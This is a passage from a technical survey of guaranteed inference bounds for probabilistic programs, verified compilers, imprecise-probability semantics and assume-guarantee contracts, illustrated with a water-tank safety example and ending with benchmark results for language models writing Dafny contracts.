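| 8 | 0.0135 | 0% | 8.745% |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 8.539% | 8.745% |
| 40 | 0.000001 | 8.744% | 8.745% |

The upper bound is exact from the start here, because a relay that is still stuck after eight minutes always causes an overflow.

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, automated this idea in a tool called Diabolo. They proved that the bounds converge to the answer whenever the program terminates with probability 1. One of their tests is a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel: if someone throws a die until it shows 6, and every throw turns out to be even, what is the expected number of throws? The answer is 1.5, because a longer series of throws is more likely to contain an odd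 number and be excluded. Many people answer 3, which would be correct if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. Diabolo took 0.15 seconds to prove that the answer lies between 1.499 and 1.501.

Bounding an average requires more than the probability of the unfinished runs, because a very small chance of an enormous value can still raise the average. Diabolo's second method searches for a proof that the probabilities shrink at least as fast as a geometric series. For one benchmark, it proved in 0.6 seconds that the expected value of a variable is below 1.5 billionths. Because the variable is always a whole number, the probability that it isn't zero is also below 1.5 billionths. Supporting the same bound on this probability by sampling, at 95 percent confidence, would take about two billion independent runs that all give zero.

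The second method can be slow and give loose bounds. For a random walk in three dimensions, Diabolo took almost five minutes to show that an expected value lies between 9 and 685,000. Its language has only non-negative integers and no direct way to multiply two variables, and the starting values must be fixed.

Beutner and colleagues had earlier built GuBPI, a tool for continuous values. A program can make any random draw from a uniform random number between 0 and 1. GuBPI divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and runs the program on each whole interval. For example, if a starting distance is 3u kilometres and u lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the distance lies between 0.3 and 0.6 kilometres. GuBPI carries these intervals through every later step, including the weights from observations, and adds up the smallest and largest possible totals. Where recursion goes too deep to follow, it substitutes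 a cruder interval that is still correct.

In GuBPI's main test, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 kilometres from home and walks random distances of up to 1 kilometre in random directions until they reach home. A step counter then shows 1.1 kilometres, with a typical error of 0.1 kilometres, and the task is to infer where the pedestrian started. Two standard sampling methods, one of them Pyro's version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave clearly different answers. GuBPI's bounds, which took 84 minutes to compute, proved that Pyro's answer was wrong. A statistical test of Pyro's sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

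Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to an undocumented assumption in Pyro's sampler, which apparently requires every run to draw the same number of random values. In this program, as in the tank program, that number varies. An engineer who had only the Pyro histogram would have had no warning of the error.

GuBPI's running time grows exponentially with the number of random values. It took 39 seconds to analyze a model that mixes two Gaussian distributions in one dimension, and four hours in two dimensions. Beutner and colleagues recommend the tool mainly for testing other inference software and for small recursive programs.

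A proof that a method is correct doesn't guarantee that the software implements the method correctly. On some benchmarks, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool that also claimed guaranteed bounds. In one case, the earlier tool gave bounds of 0.337 and 0.385 for a probability that GuBPI computed as about 0.414. A simulation with a million samples matched GuBPI's result.

### Machine-checked compilers and samplers

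Researchers have begun to verify the software in proof assistants to rule out errors. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2015) describes a compiler, written and fully proved correct in Isabelle, that turns a program in a small probabilistic research language into a formula for its density.

Proofs are harder for languages in everyday use. Stan was already popular when *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018) gave what was apparently the first formal semantics for its core. Tassarotti and Tristan, in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, then built ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan, and verified several of its main steps in the proof assistant Coq. The project describes the compiler as a prototype and aims to generate machine code that provably behaves as the Stan program prescribes.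 Even a finished version would not prove that an MCMC sampler had run for long enough.

Zar is a fully verified compiler for discrete programs, including those with unbounded loops. It produces samplers that provably draw from the right distribution. An engineer can apply the calculation for 10,000 runs to these samples without trusting the sampler's code, but the bound is still statistical.

Much recent work concerns tools for such proofs. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) verifies a compiler for cryptographic code and shows that compilation preserves random draws exactly. It notes that three well-known verified compilers, CompCert, CakeML and Vellvm, don't cover probability. *Caesar* (2026) presents a deductive verifier, which checks probabilistic programs against claims and loop invariants. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete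 Program Logic* (2026) deals with samplers for continuous values. *Iris in Lean* (2026) brings to Lean a general logic for proofs about programs, which researchers have also used for probabilistic programs.

### Where termination and undecidability set limits

No tool can find the answer for every probabilistic program. In Staton's example, a probabilistic program tosses a coin until it lands heads, then observes that a given computer program halts after exactly k steps, where k is the number of tosses. If the computer program halts, the answer is its number of steps, but if it never halts, the observation is impossible, so the normalising constant is zero and there is no answer. A tool that could always distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

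Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed in 2011 that conditioning a model with continuous values can produce a distribution that no algorithm can compute, even if an algorithm can compute the model's original distribution.

A program that terminates with probability 1 can still take infinitely many steps on average, as the lost pedestrian's walk home does. A sampler running such a program will occasionally encounter an extremely long run. If its operator stops these runs early, the remaining samples no longer follow the program's distribution.

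Despite undecidability, following any program's loops for a fixed number of rounds gives correct lower and upper bounds, but nobody can be sure in advance that more rounds will bring them closer together. If a loop runs forever with probability 0.01, the gap between the bounds never falls below 0.01. A safety model can avoid this problem by covering a fixed period. For example, a model of one day in one-minute steps loops 1,440 times and then terminates, though the exact calculation may still be too large.

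Most everyday work in Stan and Pyro fits models to data by MCMC or variational inference, so the answers can't support a safety bound by themselves. But an engineer could use Stan to estimate how often relays stick, write the estimate into a small discrete program, and prove a bound on overflows with Dice, Diabolo or a model checker. The proof would hold only for that estimate. To cover a range of possible rates, the program would need a choice with no assigned probability. Diabolo doesn't yet offer this, though Zaiser and colleagues expect they could add it.

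## Can known probabilities and plain ignorance be combined in one model?

Meter readings can supply probabilities for how much water people draw from the tank, but the maker of the tank's sensor may guarantee only that its false-alarm rate lies between 0.02 and 0.10. If a modeller enters the midpoint, 0.06, proofs about the model will depend on a number nobody measured. Economists call uncertainty without a probability Knightian, after Frank Knight's 1921 work, and ARIA wants languages that can combine it with known probabilities.

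*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the difference between known probabilities and ignorance with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Of its 90 balls, 30 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Asked to bet on a colour, most people choose red. No single distribution can justify preferring red to both other colours, because green and blue together have probability 2/3, so at least one of them must be at least as likely as red.

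A credal set describes the urn better. It is a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two members is also a member. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between green and blue. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Red's lower and upper probabilities are both 1/3, while green's are 0 and 2/3. A computer needs to store only the corners of the set, which here are the distribution that gives green 0 and the one that gives blue 0.

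### Why swapping two lines changes the answer

Consider a program with a fair coin x and an unknown bit y:

```
y = unknown()
x = sample(bernoulli(0.5))
return x == y
```

Whatever y is, the coin matches it half the time, so the probability that x equals y is exactly 1/2. Swapping the first two lines changes this under the usual semantics, even though neither line mentions the other's variable, because y may then depend on how the coin landed. The probability can now be anything from 0, if y is always the opposite of x, to 1, if y always copies x.

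The usual semantics, the convex powerset monad, gives every program a credal set. To run one program after another, it picks a distribution separately for each outcome of the first program and averages the picks, following a definition in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability* (2020). The separate picks let a later choice depend on an earlier outcome. This semantics is not commutative, so the order of unrelated steps can matter. String diagrams don't specify an order for boxes that sit side by side, so the semantics can't give every such diagram a single meaning.

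Whether y should be able to react depends on what it stands for. It should if it stands for a driver's choice, for example, since a driver can respond to a vehicle's position, but not if it stands for a sensor's false-alarm rate, which a coin toss doesn't affect. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) models a vehicle that crosses a runway while a plane is landing. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and the choice between them can depend on its position. After three imperfect sensor readings that suggest it has crossed, the probability that it is still on the runway is at most about 3.6 percent. A model that fixed these choices in advance could miss the worst case.

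### Giving each unknown a name

*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows why a model cannot keep the ordinary rules for rewriting programs and also prevent unknowns from depending on random outcomes. Its example tosses a fair coin and draws one unknown bit. If the bit is true, the result is red. Otherwise, it is green after heads and blue after tails. The corners of the credal set are "certainly red" and "half green, half blue".

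Three harmless-looking steps change the program:

1. Move the draw of the unknown bit into both branches, one for heads and one for tails.
2. Rename the bit in the tails branch, since no other code uses it there.
3. Move both draws back in front of the coin toss.

The program now has two unknown bits, so the result can also be half red and half green, or half red and half blue. Any semantics that allows all these steps has to treat a program with one unknown bit as equal to this program with two.

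A short calculation, known before this work, leads to a worse conclusion. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between them. Suppose that the order within each choice doesn't matter, that choosing between t and t gives t, and that coin tosses and unknown choices can change places. Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = t + u.

Complete ignorance would be the same as a fair coin.

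Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown a name, such as a₁. Renaming a variable in one branch no longer creates a second unknown, because both draws still have the same name. In the calculation, swapping t and u also swaps "true" and "false" for that name, so the order within an unknown choice matters and the first step of the argument fails.

The meaning of a program is then a function. It takes a setting, which assigns true or false to every name, and returns an ordinary probability distribution. If f uses the names in a and g uses the names in b, running f and then g gives

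(f then g)(z | x, a, b) = Σ f(y | x, a) · g(z | y, b),

where the sum runs over y. For each setting this is the matrix multiplication of ordinary Markov kernels, so the rules of a Markov category still apply. To recover the credal set, one takes the distributions for all the settings and adds every mixture of them.

For the coin x and the bit y, both settings of y give probability 1/2, whichever line comes first. To let y depend on x, a modeller can use one name for heads and another for tails, which brings back the range from 0 to 1. The number of names doubles with each additional coin toss, so an unknown that may depend on the results of ten tosses needs 1,024 names.

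Liell-Cock and Staton proved that, in this semantics, joining programs by name gives a credal set that is never larger than the one from the convex powerset monad, and is sometimes smaller, as in the example with the colours. They also proved that treating any more programs as equal would either confuse different credal sets or break the rules of composition, so the semantics can't do without the names.

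Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) turned the idea into string diagrams in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*. An extra wire enters a box from below for each unknown the box uses, and a box with k such wires stands for a list of 2ᵏ matrices. For circuits of bits, they found a complete set of rules by adding one symbol and one equation to the rules of Piedeleu and colleagues. They then extended the language with conditioning. *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems* (2026) applies a similar construction with external parameters to engineering design, and its examples include imprecise probability.

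### Two sensors with an unknown false-alarm rate

Suppose two sensors each have a false-alarm rate between 0.02 and 0.10. The program can name the unknown once, for both sensors, or twice:

| Names | Rates of the two sensors at the corners | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| one | (0.02, 0.02), (0.10, 0.10) | 0 |
| two | (0.02, 0.02), (0.02, 0.10), (0.10, 0.02), (0.10, 0.10) | 0.08 |

One name is appropriate for two sensors whose rate depends on a shared cause, such as a flaw in the batch they came from, but sensors from different makers are better given separate names. No theorem can settle which is right, because the answer depends on the sensors.

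Sharing a name can give a wrong answer, because the name stands for a choice between the two ends of the range and the program never tries a rate in between. Suppose the range is 0.3 to 0.7 and, once the rate is given, the sensors err independently. The probability that exactly one of them gives a false alarm is 0.42 at either end, so a program with one name reports exactly 0.42. If the true rate is 0.5, the correct probability is 0.5. Liell-Cock and Staton define an unknown as a single draw from an urn with unknown contents, and leave out repeated draws from the same urn. With two names, the program reports 0.42 to 0.58, which includes the correct probability for every pair of rates in the range. Two names are therefore the cautious choice for a safety bound, although the bound may be looser than necessary.

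### A range for an inference

For the single sensor in the section on string diagrams, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a "low" reading meant that the tank was low with probability 2/3. If we keep the prior probability of 0.1 and the detection rate of 0.9 but make the false-alarm rate an unknown f, that probability becomes

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9f).

At f = 0.02 this is 0.09 / 0.108 ≈ 0.83, and at f = 0.10 it is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. So after a "low" reading, the probability that the tank is low is between 0.5 and about 0.83.

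The general method is to apply Bayes' rule separately at each setting, discard any setting that makes the observation impossible, and then take the smallest and largest answers. Calculating with the ranges instead can give impossible answers. Suppose the prior is also unknown, between 0.05 and 0.2. The four settings give a range from 0.32 to 0.92. The numerator in Bayes' rule ranges from 0.045 to 0.18 and the denominator from 0.064 to 0.26. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives a probability of 2.8, which is impossible, because the two values come from different settings.

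Gürtler and Kaminski give an example in which the best choice for a part is the wrong one for the whole. A coin toss leads to one of two branches. The heads branch returns "yes" with probability 0.75. In the tails branch, an unknown bit selects one of two options:

- an observation that succeeds half the time, then "yes" with probability 0.5
- an observation that succeeds one time in twenty, then "yes" with probability 0.05

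Taken alone, the tails branch has an upper probability of 0.5, which comes from the option whose observation is more likely. In the whole program, that option gives 0.667. The other option gives 0.717 because its observation rejects most of the runs that came up tails. The upper probabilities of the parts therefore don't determine the upper probability of the whole program. The semantics with names remains compositional because it keeps a distribution for every setting until the end.

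An unknown choice doesn't always make the result uncertain. In the three prisoners puzzle, if nobody knows how the warden chooses when A has the pardon, the answer "B" leaves A's chance anywhere between 0 and 1/2. In the similar Monty Hall game, a host who knows which of three doors hides a car opens one that doesn't, and the player may switch. When Liell-Cock and Staton left the host's preference between doors unknown, their software calculated that a player who always switches wins with probability exactly 2/3.

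### Other ways to combine them

The convex powerset monad remains a reasonable choice for unknowns that can react, and *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2020) gives a machine-checked construction of it. However, it does not let unrelated steps be reordered freely. Two older constructions, indexed valuations and point processes, share this limitation, and each has another. Indexed valuations distinguish tossing a coin and ignoring the result from not tossing it, while point processes distinguish making an unknown choice and ignoring the result from not making it.

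Participants in an ARIA workshop in March 2024 discussed enriched relations, which assign a value to each pair of states, whereas an ordinary relation records only whether a system can get from one state to the other. They asked which system of values would capture imprecise probabilities, and left the question open. Assigning only a range to each pair would not be enough, because it would not show when several transitions depend on the same unknown.

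*A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (Aambø, 2026) uses enriched categories to compare ways of combining evidence. When two sources give ranges for the same probability, one method keeps the overlap, so 0.02 to 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.20 become 0.05 to 0.10. This method is useful for estimating a sensor's false-alarm rate from two reports, but it gives no result if the ranges don't overlap, and it doesn't calculate how the rate affects the rest of a system.

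Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is about how an agent should act when its beliefs are imprecise. In the simplest case, the agent has a credal set (a set of probability distributions) and picks the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this rule to bets. If a bet pays 100 on an event whose lower probability is q, the agent will pay at most 100q for it. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red is worth 33.3 and a bet on green is worth nothing, which explains why people prefer red. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), partly funded by ARIA, extends this line of work to agents that learn as they act, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such agents with conventional ones. These works supply a rule for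 decisions and learning, but a modeller would still need a separate language for joining models.

### What software can do today

The most established option is the model checker PRISM. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), an engineer can write a range such as [0.85, 0.95] in place of a probability, and PRISM calculates the worst and best cases over that range. If a worn relay in the tank program releases with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 each minute, the chance that it causes an overflow lies between 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058 and 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168.

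PRISM's interval models can't express that two unknown probabilities are equal. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines these models with a separate set of possible probabilities for every state and action. This makes no difference for the relay, because the same rate is the worst case at every level. If the worst case requires a shared rate to be high in one state and low in another, PRISM's bound is still safe but wider than necessary.

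noDice adds unnamed unknown choices to Dice and lets programs combine them with the conditioning that Dice already had. On some benchmarks it was faster than leading model checkers. It covers only programs without loops and with bounded numbers, and its unknowns may always react to earlier random results.

Liell-Cock and Staton built IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. IMP turns a program into the same kind of logical diagram that Dice uses, but leaves the weights of the unknown choices open. The compiler rejects a program that joins two parts that happen to use the same name, so the parts can't become linked by accident. To find exact bounds, IMP tries every setting of the unknown choices, or about a million for 20 unknowns. Finding tight bounds is #P-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every program.

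IMP also has two faster methods. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass and gives safe bounds, but they can be loose. In the example with the coin and the colours, suppose green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0. The expected score is exactly 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 5. Gradient descent searches for the worst setting step by step, but it can stop at a setting that is not the worst, so its result isn't a proof. In tests on larger versions of Ellsberg's urn, it stayed accurate only up to nine colours.

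Of these three tools, only IMP lets an engineer name a shared unknown. Its developers describe it as a simple prototype, and it handles only discrete values. The theory behind it doesn't yet cover infinite sets of outcomes or loops that make an unlimited number of unknown choices.

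## How do contracts turn checks of the parts into a check of the whole?

A compositional semantics defines what a joined system means, but it does not prove that the system is safe, and the system may have too many states to examine. Contracts let engineers divide the proof among the components. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's environment with a guarantee that the component provides while the assumption holds. If every component meets its contract and the guarantees satisfy the assumptions, engineers can prove the whole system safe without examining the internals of all the components at once.

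Contracts began in software, where Bertrand Meyer popularized "design by contract". A programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives a general theory that also covers physical systems. The work is motivated by problems in industry, and it cites a 2008 survey in which 63 percent of integration, testing and verification tasks in the car industry ran late, the highest share for any kind of design task.

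### Contracts as pairs of sets

A behaviour is a complete record of the value of every variable at every moment. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumption and G is the set that satisfy the guarantee. A component is also a set of behaviours, namely those it permits. To join two components, we keep the behaviours that both permit. A component M meets the contract if

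M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, whenever M behaves in a way that satisfies the assumption, it also satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose a pump's contract assumes normal voltage and guarantees 6 litres a minute. If the voltage drops, the pump may do anything. We can therefore add every behaviour with abnormal voltage to G without changing which pumps meet the contract. This step, called saturation, replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. Two saturated contracts are equal exactly when they accept the same environments and the same components. The formulas below require saturated contracts.

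A contract C′ refines C if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. A pump that delivers 6 litres a minute at any voltage meets a refinement of the first pump's contract, so it can replace the first pump anywhere.

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give these formulas for combining contracts:

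| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| conjunction of C₁ and C₂ | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| composition of C₁ and C₂ | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| quotient of C by C₁ | A ∩ G₁ | (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁) |

Conjunction applies two contracts to one component. Suppose a second contract for the pump assumes a room below 40 °C and guarantees low noise. Under the conjunction, a pump in a hot room with normal voltage must still deliver its 6 litres. A related operation, merging, requires the pump to meet its guarantees only when the voltage is normal and the room is below 40 °C.

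Composing two contracts gives a contract for the two components joined together. It guarantees everything that the two contracts guarantee. It assumes that the environment satisfies both A₁ and A₂, except for whatever the two guarantees already ensure. For example, if the controller guarantees that the pump starts in time, the environment no longer has to ensure it. Composition also preserves refinement, so if two suppliers each deliver a component that meets a refinement of its agreed contract, the joined system meets the composed contract. The suppliers don't need to see each other's designs.

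Given a contract for the whole system and one for the part we already have, the quotient gives the contract for the missing part. The missing part may assume that the environment satisfies the whole system's assumption and that the existing part keeps its guarantee. It must ensure the whole system's guarantee and the existing part's assumption. This is the loosest contract that works, so a component completes the system exactly when it meets this contract. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, report that nobody had a formula for the quotient before their project. They used the quotient to find missing functions in an arithmetic circuit and in a vehicle network for avoiding collisions.

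*The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) traces the algebra of contracts back to Negulescu's "process spaces", a theory of concurrent programs. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) formalizes contracts in the proof assistant Coq. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) connects them to category theory, where a tensor product is a standard way to combine two objects.

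### Proving the tank safe from its parts

As before, the level of the water tank must stay between 0 and 100 litres. The tank system's three components have these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| sensor | none | the reading is within 2 litres of the level |
| controller | none | the pump runs exactly when the reading is below 50 |
| tank | users draw 0 to 4 litres a minute; the pump is on below 48 litres and off from 52 | a level that starts between 44 and 58 stays there |

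We first check that the sensor and the controller together guarantee what the tank's contract assumes about the pump. We already showed this when we composed the two earlier and found that the pump is on below 48 litres and off at 52 or above. This check doesn't use the tank's size or the pump's capacity.

Next we check that the tank meets its own contract. The pump adds 6 litres a minute when it is on, and users draw up to 4:

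| Level now | Pump | Level after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to just under 48 | on | 46 to 54 |
| 48 to just under 52 | on or off | 44 to 58 |
| 52 to 58 | off | 48 to 58 |

Every level in the last column lies between 44 and 58, so a level that starts in this range never leaves it. This check does not use the sensor.

Finally, a half-full tank starts at 50 litres, and the range from 44 to 58 lies within 0 to 100, so the tank is safe. The composed contract still assumes that users draw between 0 and 4 litres a minute, because no component guarantees this.

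### Changing the sensor

Now suppose the engineer installs a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 5 litres. Its contract doesn't refine the old one, so the old proof may no longer work. Here the first check fails. At a level of 47, the sensor may read 51, and the controller then leaves the pump off, although the tank's contract assumes it is on. The table for the tank is still correct, but it depends on an assumption that may now be false.

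With the new sensor, the pump is certain to be on only below 45 litres and certain to be off only from 55. The engineer can write these limits into the tank's assumption and redo the table:

| Level now | Pump | Level after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 41 to just under 45 | on | 43 to 51 |
| 45 to just under 55 | on or off | 41 to 61 |
| 55 to 61 | off | 51 to 61 |

The level now stays between 41 and 61, which still meets the specification. The controller's contract and the proof that the controller meets it haven't changed. In general, an error of up to ε litres gives a range from 46 − ε to 56 + ε, so the tank is safe with any error up to 44 litres.

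An engineer who has not yet bought a sensor can work backwards from the tank, the controller and the specification to what the sensor must do. If the level is at least 4, one minute's draw can't empty the tank, and if it is at most 94, one minute of pumping can't make it overflow. The sensor therefore only needs to read below 50 when the level is under 4 and at least 50 when the level is over 94. From 4 to 94, it may report anything. This contract refines the quotient, and two simple float switches could meet it.

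### When contracts depend on each other

In the tank proof, the sensor's contract had no assumptions. A real sensor may be accurate only while the level is between 0 and 100 litres. The sensor's and the tank's guarantees then depend on each other, and circular reasoning like this can lead to false conclusions.

Suppose two components have outputs x and y, each either 0 or 1. One guarantees that x is 1 if y is 1, and the other guarantees that y is 1 if x is 1. Both contracts are satisfied if both outputs are 1, but also if both are 0, so the contracts don't establish that both outputs are 1. The composition formula gives only the guarantee x = y, under the assumption that x and y are not both 0. Nothing outside the two components can ensure that assumption, because the components themselves produce x and y.

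A time delay can make this circular reasoning valid. Suppose both outputs are 1 at step 0, and each component sets its output to 1 if the other's output was 1 one step earlier. If both outputs are 1 at step n, both are 1 at step n + 1, so by induction they are always 1. The starting values matter, because if both outputs started at 0, the same components could leave them at 0 forever.

The tank works the same way:

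1. At the start, the level is 50, which is within the sensor's working range.
2. If the level is between 44 and 58 at minute n, the sensor is accurate at minute n, so the pump is on or off as the tank's contract assumes.
3. The level is then between 44 and 58 at minute n + 1.

The sensor responds immediately, but the level depends on the pump's action during the minute before. One delay somewhere in each loop is enough.

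This argument works for safety claims, which say that something bad never happens. If such a claim fails, some component must be the first to break its guarantee. All the others had kept theirs until then, so that component's assumption held, and its own check had ruled out a failure under that assumption. The argument doesn't work for claims that something good eventually happens, because they can fail without any component being the first to break its guarantee. For example, two drivers at a junction could each promise to go one second after the other does, and both would keep the promise by waiting forever.

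### Software for working with contracts

The tool *Pacti* (2023) computes compositions and quotients for contracts over input and output variables. In one example, the whole system takes an input i of at most 1 and must return an output of at most 2i + 1. The engineer has a first stage that accepts any i up to 2 and returns a value o of at most 2i. The missing second stage doesn't receive i, so its contract can mention only o and the final output. A suitable contract assumes o ≤ 2 and guarantees an output of at most o + 1, which is at most 2i + 1 because o ≤ 2i.

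Removing variables like i is the main computation in Pacti. The resulting contract refines the quotient, so any component that meets it will complete the system, but the contract may be stricter than necessary. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (October 2026) extended the method to a class of contracts in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

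Other tools check contracts against an architecture model, which describes a system's components and how they connect. AGREE, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, does this for models in the architecture language AADL, using induction over time steps. GUMBO is the contract language of HAMR, a toolchain that generates code from architecture models, including SysML v2 models.

HAMR's documentation gives an example with seven components that run in a fixed cycle. A generator produces two numbers between −100 and 100, and a splitter separates them. One branch adds 1 to the first number, then limits the result to the same range. The other branch subtracts 1 from the second number. A merger recombines the pair and passes it to a consumer, which assumes both numbers are between −200 and 200.

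The proof is by induction over cycles. The starting state must satisfy a chosen condition. Before each component runs, the facts established so far must imply its assumption, and after it runs, its guarantee supplies new facts. At the end of the cycle, the chosen condition must hold again. Further checks show that the order in which the two branches run doesn't matter.

For four properties of the system, HAMR generated 111 conditions, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, proved all of them. In an early draft, one condition failed. The component that adds 1 assumes an input between −1,000 and 1,000, to avoid numerical overflow, but the draft didn't carry forward the fact that its input was between −100 and 100. The failed condition showed where the missing fact belonged. The system proof takes the component contracts as axioms, and Verus checks each component's code against its contract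 in a separate run.

### Do smaller proofs save work?

The range from 44 to 58 litres is an inductive invariant of the tank. It holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the safety claim. Finding such an invariant for a large system is hard because every step of every component has to preserve it. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) split the system, find an invariant for each part under a contract, and combine them into an invariant for the whole.

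The first test was two-phase commit, a protocol that keeps databases consistent. A manager asks several databases whether they are ready to commit a transaction, then tells them all to commit or all to abort. No database may commit while another aborts. The databases' contract assumes that no database receives an order to commit before all have reported that they are ready, or after any has received an order to abort. The manager and the network must guarantee both conditions.

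Endive, an automatic tool, took 34.8 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol. When the protocol was split into three parts and all three searches ran in parallel, the slowest took 30.4 seconds. This small gain depends on running the searches in parallel, because the two longest alone take about 46 seconds when run one after the other.

The second test, a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database in agreement, shows a larger difference. Endive failed on the whole protocol, so Dardik and Kang wrote an invariant by hand and proved it in 1,686 steps. The proofs for the three parts took 372 steps in total (61, 123 and 188). Endive found the invariant for only one part, and Dardik and Kang wrote the other two by hand, so the comparison of proof lengths depends partly on how they wrote the invariants. The contracts also made the design easier to understand. For instance,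 they showed that one part guarantees a single leader in each term of office and another relies on that guarantee, so an engineer could replace the election method without redoing the other part's proof.

Dardik and Kang use only chains of contracts, in which each part relies on the one before, and leave circular reasoning to future work.

Neural networks can also be verified in pieces. Verifiers often run out of memory on large networks, so *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into a sequence of smaller problems. Its tool, CoVeNN, computes the assumptions that link these problems and refines them when they are too imprecise. On 7 networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers.

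Imprecise assumptions about a part's inputs can weaken what is provable about the whole. Suppose the first half of a network always produces two equal numbers between 0 and 1, and the second half subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. If the second half's contract assumes only that each number is between 0 and 1, the tightest provable range for the result is −1 to 1. Adding the assumption that the numbers are equal makes it possible to prove that the result is exactly 0.

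### Who writes the contracts?

CoVeNN computes its assumptions automatically, and Pacti can derive one contract from others. In most other cases, people write the contracts. Dardik and Kang split both protocols by hand and wrote all the formulas that link the parts. In industry, a manufacturer may write contracts for its suppliers. Benveniste and colleagues describe contracts as a technical counterpart to legal agreements between companies. They report that supply-chain projects often fail because the specification leaves out conditions of use, such as how often a part breaks down or which resources it shares with others. Writing these assumptions into a contract helps engineers find incompatibilities before they assemble the parts.

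AI models could take over some of this work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Success Does Not Compose* with DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program has two to five functions that pass data to one another. The functions form a chain in 300 of the programs, and more complicated patterns that never loop back in the rest. The researchers removed the functions' contracts and asked language models to write new ones that the verifier would accept.

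With eight attempts per program, the best model succeeded on only 2 percent of the chains. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had succeeded more than 58 percent of the time. In a preprint with an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 900 failures. The most common problem, in 39 percent of cases, was a contract adequate for its own function but not for its neighbours. In one program, a function that adds up a number's digits was correct, but its contract didn't guarantee a result of at least 0. The next function needed that guarantee, so the verifier rejected the whole program.

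The way the benchmark was made is evidence against the preprint's claim that the low scores come from a fundamental limit in how language models are built. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the original programs into Dafny and wrote their contracts, working on small fragments and revising them up to ten times in response to the verifier's errors. It produced a verified program in 47 percent of 1,200 attempts. The same model scored about 3 percent on the benchmark, where it had to write all the contracts at once without such feedback. Claude could also adjust the code while translating, so the two tasks aren't identical, but working on small fragments with feedback clearly made a large difference.

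The models in the preprint are also old. Nobody appears to have published a DafnyCOMP score for a 2026 model, but scores on related tests have risen sharply. On DafnyBench, where a model restores missing proof hints in a program, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a rise in the best score from about 68 to about 89 percent. The models it compared solved about 96 percent of the tasks between them. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run the proof checker and correct its own mistakes, on CLEVER, a benchmark in Lean. The agent wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems. It completed the whole task, from specification to proved program, for 98.1 percent of the problems whose premises were consistent.

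These tests mostly cover separate functions, so they don't show how well current models write contracts that have to fit together. High scores on DafnyBench may also overstate general ability. *Re:Form* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write Dafny specifications, found that fine-tuning on examples was enough for its model to outperform much larger commercial ones on DafnyBench. It therefore built its own test with multi-function programs, confusingly named DafnyComp.

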